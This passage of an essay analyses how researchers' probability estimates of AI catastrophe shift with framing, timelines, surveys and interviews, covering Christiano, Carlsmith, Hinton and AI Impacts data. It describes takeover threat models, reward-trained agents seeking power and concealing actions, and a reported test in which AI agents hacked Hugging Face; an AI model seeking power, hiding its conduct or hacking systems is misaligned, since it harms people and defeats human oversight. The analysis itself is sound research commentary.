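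He reasoned that AI may soon be able to do all the research that goes into improving AI, perhaps within several months or several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which might motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this was more than theoretical.

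He also gave 15% in 2023 for a takeover by human-built AI, but that estimate had no calendar deadline, and the new one runs only to September 2029. As with Hinton, the date has changed far more than the percentage. Semafor and Axios quoted his warning without the footnote, which put the risk over the coming year at 4%.

Two months later he gave a series of lectures in Toronto. According to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He said any number would be a subjective opinion, but that the odds would be "something like a coin flip" if people developed AI as quickly and easily as they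 could. He hoped the actual risk was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast.

The coin flip is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world where nobody tried to prevent a takeover. The conditions aren't identical, but they are similar enough to suggest that his view of carelessly built AI has hardly changed. He has, however, changed his estimate of how soon somebody could build it.

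Listeners quickly lost track of the condition. In his introduction to the same lectures, the podcaster Rob Wiblin gives 50% as the risk without significant extra precautions, then talks about driving the risk "down from 50%", as if it were the current level. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", which removes Christiano's condition and adds a deadline. Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving a chance of maybe 20% that AI disrupts normal life within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage, which is a much broader event than a takeover.

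His most widely reported remark contained no percentage. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him telling the audience that for most of them an AI accident was "the most likely reason they will die". Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, causes about a quarter of deaths there. If AI kills a share *p* of the audience and a quarter of the rest die of cancer, AI is the more likely cause only when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/4, or above 20%. His 2023 estimate for most humans dying soon after powerful AI is built was also 20%, though that number included deaths without a takeover.

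### Whether he updated between September and November

Christiano gave another estimate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) as saying the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

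This may not be a rise from the 4% in his September footnote, although it sounds like one. In percentage points, 4% is nearer to 1% than to 10%, but 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Someone who thinks in ratios could therefore call 4% "more like" 10%.

There is better evidence of updating in the estimates behind his odds of takeover. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds. He attributed the change to AI systems doing far better than he expected in mathematics and computer science research, and to METR's study of Anthropic's private data, which was consistent with a rough doubling in the pace of progress over the previous six to twelve months. A change of this size is within the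 daily variation he described in 2023, but he presented this one as a revision and gave reasons and dates.

In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz wrote that there had been "too much updating" after the METR study, partly because people were catching up on earlier evidence they had underweighted. He thought the study had found what one would have expected from the public trends. If so, it should have changed a rational forecaster's odds very little.

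### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in April 2021. It estimates the chance that AI systems which seek power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

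He meant systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. The right-hand column below gives the running product of the probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
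| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. Because he had written out the chain of premises, critics could say where they disagreed. If he had only said "about 5%" in an interview, a listener could only have called it too high or too low. One reviewer explained in July 2021 that he thought the risk was substantially lower, mainly because people would find it much easier to correct misbehaving systems than Carlsmith supposed. That objection applies mostly to the fifth premise, so the reviewer could accept Carlsmith's view of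 how soon such systems would be possible and still reach a much smaller total.

One drawback of splitting the story into premises is that a long chain tends to produce a low number. Six premises at 80% each sound like a fairly confident case, but their product is only 26%. The chain also covers only one kind of catastrophe, leaving out others such as people using AI as a weapon.

A commenter on the draft raised a related worry, that people concerned about AI had tended to publish the lowest number in their range of reasonable predictions. He mentioned a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which gave a 1 to 10% chance of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe within a century. If researchers chose low numbers to seem respectable, they would be understating the risk to suit their audience, whereas sceptics usually suspect them of exaggerating it.

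### Why Carlsmith went above 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives a new total without new odds for each premise, so the revision is less well documented than the original. But the original chain of premises still limits which changes could explain the increase.

Expecting advanced AI sooner can't be the whole explanation for his higher estimate. Even if he had become certain that such systems would be possible by 2070, raising the first premise from 65% to 100% would have brought the total only to 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or stopped relying on the chain.

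Raising his probabilities for the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have doubled the total to 10.4%, though none of them would have moved by more than 12 percentage points. A person can therefore double her p(doom) without a dramatic change of mind, and might struggle to give a journalist a single reason for it.

A year later, in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith discussed why people worry more when a system such as GPT-4 comes out. This makes sense if the system is better than they expected, but many had already expected AI to become this capable and were reacting to seeing it up close. By the martingale rule, they should have been that worried already. Carlsmith thought his own gut feelings had lagged behind his arguments in this way.

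His record therefore contains evidence both for and against him. It shows that he revised a clearly defined forecast, keeping the same event and deadline, and that he suspected he should have had some of his growing worry earlier. An interviewer who heard "5%" in 2021 and "above 10%" in 2022 could not have learned either of these things from the numbers alone.

### Larger changes, in both directions

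By December 2023, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. In terms of odds, it rose from about 1 to 4 to more than 4 to 1, roughly a sixteenfold increase or more. The day-to-day variation Christiano described couldn't plausibly explain a change that large. But without a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's, the two figures don't show whether Hendrycks changed his view of the technology, of how soon it would arrive or of how recklessly companies would compete.

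David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, moved almost as far the other way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, which lowered his odds by a factor of between 8 and 19. He said the new estimate held even if nobody made further progress on alignment.

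The article describes two developments that had reassured researchers in general. Language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, and each new model is a modest step from the last, so developers can make mistakes and correct them. Dalrymple's case shows that experts who look harder at AI don't always become more afraid. He revised his estimate six months before AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company Hugging Face, an incident that Christiano considers close to a rehearsal for a takeover attempt. Two well-informed people could therefore have revised their estimates in opposite directions in the same year partly because they were using evidence from different months.

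The economist Noah Smith put his p(doom) at 0.1% in a December 2025 debate with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*. The title of his return episode, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, implies a new estimate of about 1%. Smith explained that he had previously been thinking mainly about a different danger. His main scenario was now something much worse than COVID-19, and the rise of AI agents had helped change his mind.

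His explanation could hold even if he were no more worried about the original danger than before. If he still gave that danger 0.1% and added 0.9% for a route he had overlooked, his total would be 1%. The increase would correct an omission, not just change a definition, because a complete estimate of doom from AI should have included both routes from the start.

The setting might also have had some influence. Shapira congratulated Smith, saying it was rare to see a prominent intellectual change his mind so much. The political streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) at the end of a conversation with Shapira in February 2026, from which people quote a figure of 5%. He may have heard a good argument or made a friendly concession to a host who had pressed him for an hour.

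### Speakers who gave their definitions

Alexander's March 2023 list had the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%. In October 2026, Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50%. He said the answer depended on the definition of doom, and he was including every way humans might doom themselves with AI playing some causal role. A war that begins over AI chips might count. The higher numbers are therefore poor evidence that he had grown more worried about AI itself turning on people.

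Definitions can also keep a number low. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan insists his p(doom) by 2050 is "literally zero". Yet he gives a 5% chance that by then people will have discarded every human body and moved to a silicon substrate. Many listeners would call that extinction, but Narayanan evidently sees it as humanity continuing in another form. He and someone with a p(doom) of 5% might therefore expect the same future.

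Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave two numbers in one conversation with Shapira in August 2025. He put his overall p(doom) at 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three quarters of his p(doom).

A reader of Christiano's post thought this share of three quarters was far too high, based on Christiano's own figures. Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying and 46% for an irreversibly ruined future, a ratio of 43%, and some people might survive even when most die. If Buterin accepted that ratio and kept his 9%, his p(doom) would have to rise to about 21%. He could equally defend the three quarters, but because he gave the second number, readers can at least see what to dispute.

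Alexander has defined his terms for the other part of the calculation, how soon the technology will arrive. He wrote *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, after somebody misrepresented his beliefs, and Christiano had written his post in similar circumstances. Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Anyone who accepts those probabilities and thinks only AGI could cause a catastrophe can't consistently put the odds of one by 2034 above 50%.

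### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the value of a steady number

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has barely changed his estimate. In his 2023 list, Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk was above 90%, and people now usually quote him at above 95%. The title of the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so his overall odds may be a little lower.

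His steadiness alone doesn't show that he has thought the question through, because a stubborn person at 95% would have the same flat record as a rational one. A rational person at 95% should rarely move much. By the measure that Augenblick and Rabin use, her expected total movement can't exceed 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, less than a fifth of the limit for someone who starts at 50%. The chance that she ever falls to 50% is at most one in ten.

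Yudkowsky's responses to particular evidence are more informative. The gradual progress that reassured other researchers did not reassure him, and according to Transformer he still fears that there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes before AGI arrives. This reply is specific enough that people can partly check it, by looking at whether developers are finding and fixing faults faster than AI is improving. It would be a bad sign if he conceded that they were but kept the same odds.

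Narayanan's estimate of zero is just as steady, but he defends it differently. When Shapira asked whether an incident far more shocking than the Hugging Face hack could make doom seem real to him, Narayanan replied that he already expected "way, way crazier things". Because he already expects such incidents, almost no news short of extinction would change his estimate.

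## Surveys: how wording and repetition move the answer

Researchers who survey a large group can test how wording affects its answers by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. They can also ask again a year or two later. The results give a rough idea of how much a stated probability can vary without any new evidence or change of audience. They describe the group as a whole, so they don't show what Geoffrey Hinton, for example, would have said on the same day to a differently worded question.

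### Four ways to ask about the worst outcome

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question about extinction. Everyone received a general question, which asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

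Each researcher also received one, and only one, of three direct questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
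| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General question: long-run impact is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%.

In the first two rows, extinction from losing control of AI got higher average odds than extinction from AI advances in general, which is impossible because the first is only one form of the second. Each researcher answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. But the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs, and by my calculation chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The same two wordings produced a gap in the same direction in 2022, when the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. Mentioning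 a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The medians overstate the effect of the wording. People like round numbers, so few say 7% or 8%, and the median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. It doubled here because 51% of the group given the second wording said 10% or more, compared with 47% of the other group.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean estimate from 16.2% to 14.4%. A deadline should lower the estimate, though chance could explain a gap of this size. Taken at face value, the two means imply that researchers expected nearly 90% of the risk to fall within a century, which is reasonable for a group that gave even odds of machines that outperform humans at every task by 2047. A distant deadline therefore makes little difference, but the deadlines of ten or thirty years that interviewers often use could change the answer far more.

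These small changes in wording explain very little of the disagreement among researchers. The mean answer to each direct question is within three points of the combined mean of about 16.6%, while individual answers typically differ from that combined mean by more than 20 points. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 3 between wordings and about 560 in total, so wording accounts for roughly 0.6% of the variation.

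The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found similar disagreement when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a single defined outcome, extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others thought it was low. A third group said too little was known to make an estimate. So Hinton and Yann LeCun would probably still disagree even if every interviewer asked them the same question.

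AI Impacts compared nearly identical wordings, but Dario Amodei has given odds for events that differ much more, so the survey results don't directly apply to differences between one person's answers.

### What happens when the worst outcome has company

The last row of the table compares two answers given by nearly all the same people in one questionnaire. Their mean estimate was 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes, and about 16.6% when they considered extinction or disempowerment directly. The mean rose by more than seven points even though respondents had no time to learn anything new about AI between the two answers.

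For the general question, researchers had to assume that highly capable machines will exist, which should, if anything, have raised the odds of disaster by excluding futures in which nobody builds them. A researcher could still have answered consistently if she thought less capable AI might also destroy humanity, or if she didn't consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad. But the format probably contributed to the difference, because people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the good ones, which they can ignore when asked only about extinction.

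Interviewers usually ask only about catastrophe. If this effect carries over to interviews, a speaker who had to give odds for the whole range of futures would often give catastrophe a lower number.

An average rise of seven points could mean that everyone added seven points, or that a tenth of the researchers added 70 while the rest gave the same answer twice. Anyone who wants to apply the result to Hinton would need to know which is closer to the truth.

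### Tiny odds and large percentages

The largest known effect of format was found among members of the public. In the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. College graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats, and their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. They gave much lower estimates when they saw example odds of other unlikely events.

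Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. If one format produced an answer of 5%, an answer a million times lower would be 1 in 20 million. A government told that the risk was 5% would treat AI as an emergency, but at 1 in 20 million it would have little reason to act.

Neither format is obviously correct. People who think in whole percentages may say 1% when they mean "almost certainly not", because 0.001% sounds fussy. Example odds show them that they can give much smaller numbers, but may also suggest that the answer should be as small as the examples. The simplest explanation for such a huge gap is that most of the graduates had no settled estimate and took their sense of scale from the question. An interviewer who mentions 10% can similarly push the answer up.

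LeCun chose the asteroid as his comparison, and Hinton chose the bus. They do disagree about the technology, but these choices may make the gap between their numbers much larger than it would be if both had to give a percentage, or if both first looked at the odds of several rare disasters.

AI researchers might be harder to influence than other graduates. Grace and colleagues note that the researchers have quantitative training, and that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of extremely bad outcomes. If familiarity with unlikely events pushed people towards tiny numbers, we might expect those researchers to give lower odds. I find this only partly reassuring, because people who become worried about AI are likely to spend more time thinking about it. A direct test would be to show example odds to a random half of the researchers.

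### When the question is about a date

AI Impacts also found that wording had a large effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. These forecasts matter because changes in expected dates explain much of the change in Hinton's and Paul Christiano's statements. Half of the researchers named the years by which they gave AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of matching people. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Grace and colleagues report that researchers put the 50% chance 17 years away when asked for years and 34 years away when asked for probabilities.

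This 17-year gap is larger than the shift that attracted the most attention in the results, the 13-year move in the combined forecast for even odds, from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. That shift was still real, because researchers using either method in 2023 expected the machines sooner than the combined forecast from 2022. But a person who told one interviewer "2040" and later gave another a low probability for that date might not have changed her mind.

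An even larger gap appeared between two descriptions of nearly the same achievement. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. The people who ran the survey don't know why they differ. Researchers considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, before they answered about all occupations, and thinking through these examples may have made full automation seem harder.

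*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that framing a question differently substantially changes the results of expert surveys. In an interview, simply rewording the question about timing could move a speaker's expected date by many years and so change her odds of catastrophe this decade.

### Different wording or different people

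A gap between answers to two versions of a question can safely be attributed to wording only if similar people answered both. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to versions, which spreads optimists and pessimists about evenly between the groups. When the answers come from separate surveys, the gap may instead reflect differences in who responded.

Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the first one in the AI Impacts table. Their mean answer was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about three times the researchers' 16.2%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered after more than two years of further progress in AI. The organisers had also added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", and people picked from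 ranges instead of writing their own number. As with most comparisons between interviews, nobody can say how much each difference contributed, though the organisers could have isolated the effect of the wording by giving half the audience the original question.

Inviting people at random doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because they choose whether to reply. About 15% of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum thread about the results, Christiano wrote that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome might represent only about 20% of researchers.

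His arithmetic is easy to check. If 18 in every 100 researchers are worried, and they reply three times as often as the other 82, they provide 54 answers for every 82 from the others and make up about 40% of the sample. Correcting for this bias would roughly halve the apparent share of worried researchers, but would still leave nearly one in five.

There is some evidence against a bias that large. AI Impacts paid participants, gave few hints about the subject in its invitations and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Grace and colleagues report that only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so people with a cause to promote probably didn't dominate the sample. But this also means that many respondents may have made up a number on the spot, as people do in interviews.

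### Asking a group again

AI Impacts has repeated its main survey questions, and the average odds of extinction have changed little. The mean answer to the first question was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and researchers brought forward their forecasts of human-level machines by 13 years. As with Hinton and Christiano, the expected date changed much more than the odds.

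But answers to the general question suggested that researchers had become less afraid. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. A reporter could therefore have used the same two surveys to write that researchers' fears had eased or that they hadn't changed.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, says the organisation sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the first question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

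The doubling again comes mainly from a few people moving from one round number to the next. Across all three direct questions combined, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. More than a quarter gave at least 25%. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but these figures don't suggest that the typical researcher doubled her estimate.

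The date by which respondents gave even odds of human-level machines kept moving closer, reaching 2042. The 2026 review cites an older finding that forecasters tend to place such AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The AI Impacts results don't fit that pattern well, because the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

All of these are comparisons between groups, and a stable group average can hide large individual changes. If half of a group raises its estimate from 5% to 20% while the other half lowers its estimate from 20% to 5%, the mean stays at 12.5% and the distribution of answers stays the same, even though each person's odds have changed almost fivefold. Measuring these changes requires asking the same people again and comparing each person's answers.

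### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which people gave estimates before and after debating one another. Some were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and others were experts on AI or other dangers. Grace and colleagues give the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
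| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were small, and the AI experts' 95% interval ran from 0.49% to 10%, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But the superforecasters' interval ended at 0.75%, which makes it unlikely that the two groups really agreed. Both groups were estimating the same event by the same date, so different definitions can't explain much of the gap.

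These medians don't show how far individuals moved during the debate. The institute later paired people worried about AI with sceptics for several weeks, which also makes it possible to follow individuals. To compare the participants with Hinton or Christiano, we would want to know how much each person's odds typically changed and the reason they gave.

In a Delphi survey, experts read one another's reasoning between rounds and revise their estimates. The MIT study that defined catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses used this method with 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025. By the last round, their answers should have been closer to all-things-considered views than to independent impressions. If their estimates converged, they may have heard better arguments or simply given weight to one another's opinions.

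According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards were in place, they put only five above 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI every month. Its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, included new forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that in late spring the institute also asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, or around 800 million people. That is 800 times the death toll in MIT's definition.

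Members of the panel predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average prediction was 23%. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report at first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, which is a different quantity, and the institute corrected it after criticism.

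The two statements can differ greatly. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 of every 100 colleagues to call it rapid. Her answer to the original question is 23%, though her probability of rapid progress is zero. Another panelist, who thinks there is a 23% chance that every panelist will call progress rapid and a 77% chance that none will, would also answer 23% but mean something very different.

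### Familiarity and concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with various technical ideas and their agreement with statements about AI risk.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For instance, 63% had at most heard the name "instrumental convergence", the technical term for Hinton's argument that gaining power helps with almost any goal. But everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms.

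People who are already worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety or make it their job, so familiarity could be a result of concern, and sceptics might not worry more if they read more. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, who may have had other things in common besides their knowledge. LeCun argues in detail against the idea that AI will develop hostile goals by itself, so unfamiliarity can't explain his low odds.

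Field found two clusters of belief that seem more useful for understanding why named people disagree. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always turn off. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. In his July 2025 reply to LeCun, Hinton largely argued for the second view over the first. Two people who disagree on this could give very different odds even if they agreed on the event, the deadline and the conditions.

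Field's survey also shows why "concerned" is a poor substitute for a number. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. Since these shares add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two answers are consistent, because someone can think a 2% risk deserves attention and still think Hinton's 10 to 20% is too high.

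### From a group to a named speaker

The AI Impacts results offer a rough yardstick for changes between interviews. The odds roughly doubled from the general question to the direct one, from about 1:10 to 1:5. Hinton's rise from 10% to the top of his later range is about that size, and Amodei's rise from the middle of his 2023 range to 25% is smaller. Differences in the question could therefore be enough to explain either change.

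The much larger swings in Dan Hendrycks's and David Dalrymple's odds are harder to explain this way. The million-fold effect among college graduates was larger than either swing, but it came from showing some of them a list of tiny odds, whereas Hendrycks and Dalrymple gave ordinary percentages each time. Both men had also studied the subject for years. I think they probably changed their minds, although surveys of other people can't prove it.

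A more basic problem with this yardstick is that the same wording may affect people very differently. A wording that raises a group's mean by seven points might not move someone who has already defined her terms, but might greatly move someone who has never considered the subject. Christiano has published separate probabilities for several events, so a vague question should move him less than it moves most researchers, at least if he says which event he means.

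The groups may also be the wrong ones for comparison. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think their sample probably contains too few people from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew on. The campaign group Palisade Research filmed interviews with people from those companies, and the first twelve include some much higher estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to accept. Neither the 10% median nor Irving's interview can show whether he is unusually worried for someone in his position or whether his colleagues privately agree with him.

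Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeats the objection that no data support p(doom). A larger survey wouldn't answer that objection, because agreement among respondents could reflect either knowledge of the technology or a shared habit of saying 5% or 10% when unsure.

Finally, survey respondents answer anonymously, so they have no reason to worry about how an employer, an investor or a senator will react to their numbers. This makes surveys useful for studying the effects of wording separately from those of publicity, but they can't be used to measure how much a chief executive's odds would change if nobody was going to quote him.

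## Audience effects and improvised answers

In two of the explanations, a stated probability doesn't report a settled belief, because the speaker improvises the number or adapts it to the listener. Psychologists and economists have studied both behaviors through experiments and models.

### How a number in the question gets into the answer

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They were asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than that number, and then to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. People start from whatever number is available and don't move far enough from it, an effect called anchoring. Paying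 participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

Anchoring on one part of a calculation could make someone's p(doom) too high or too low. Seven steps that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 48% of the time, but people tend to guess higher because they start from 90%. Seven dangers that each have a 10% chance give a 52% chance of at least one, and people tend to guess lower. So someone who pictures doom as a chain of steps, as Joe Carlsmith did, would probably overestimate it if they skipped the multiplication, while someone who pictures many separate routes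 to doom would probably underestimate it.

### The 10% on Newsnight

On 9 September 2026, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton if he put the odds of AI killing everybody in the next ten years above 10%. The experimenters asked the same kind of question after spinning the wheel. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had posted the figure and the deadline the day before, though the Chinese news site ifeng.com credited them to Jacob Coxon.

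NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that Hinton first said people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody really knew how to estimate the risk. Derbyshire replied that he had just said 10% didn't seem unreasonable. He said "Yes", and she said "Wow... oh my God." The BBC's post on X, reproduced in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity*, quotes only those last three remarks, so anyone who read it without playing the video missed his doubts.

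Hinton's earlier interviews fit anchoring quite well. In March 2023 a CBS reporter asked him for a number without suggesting one, and he said only that it was between "naught percent and 100 percent". In July 2025 Nicholas Thompson suggested 20% within 20 years, and Hinton more or less agreed. On Newsnight he accepted 10% within ten years.

But Hinton had already been giving 10 to 20% for two years, so both suggestions were numbers he might have chosen himself. They also imply almost the same rate, since a steady risk that reaches 20% in 20 years is about 10.6% per decade. And he dismissed 1% on Newsnight, so he wouldn't have agreed to every number. Derbyshire could have tested this better by suggesting 3% or 40%.

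Even a strong anchoring effect would be hard to see in Hinton's answers. In the wheel experiment, raising the anchor by 55 points raised the median estimate by 20, or about 0.36 points for each point added to the anchor. If Hinton were equally suggestible, a question about 30% would have moved his answer from 10% to about 17%, still within his usual range. The deadline is more likely to have come from the question, because he had rarely tied his odds to a single decade before.

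A wheel of fortune also carries no information about Africa, whereas Hubinger leads alignment research at a company that builds these systems. Hinton could reasonably have updated towards Hubinger's estimate.

Calling an estimate "not unreasonable" is also weaker than giving one, since someone who privately believed 5% or 20% could say the same of 10%. International Business Times still listed "Hinton's 10%" beside Hubinger's figure as one of several different numbers. A reader could easily assume the two experts had reached similar answers separately, when Hinton was responding to Hubinger's estimate.

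### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People who have a probability in mind usually round it before they say it. An early version of *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, which uses a long-running survey of older Americans, reports that answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. In the published version, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) found that each person's rounding habits were quite stable over the years. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle. If Hinton is like that half, his 10% could easily be a rounded 7% or 13%, but it probably isn't a rounded 1%, because he would say 1% or 2% if he meant it.

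Giustinelli and colleagues also found that people choose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Dario Amodei gave both numbers in Washington in September 2025. If he was rounding to the nearest quarter, his actual estimate could have been anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%. That interval includes most of the 10 to 25% range he gave in 2023, so rounding alone could explain the apparent rise.

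Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some people who have to produce their own number say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. In surveys that asked for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, too many people answered 50. The excess disappeared when the researchers offered a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 respondents to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Respondents then said whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

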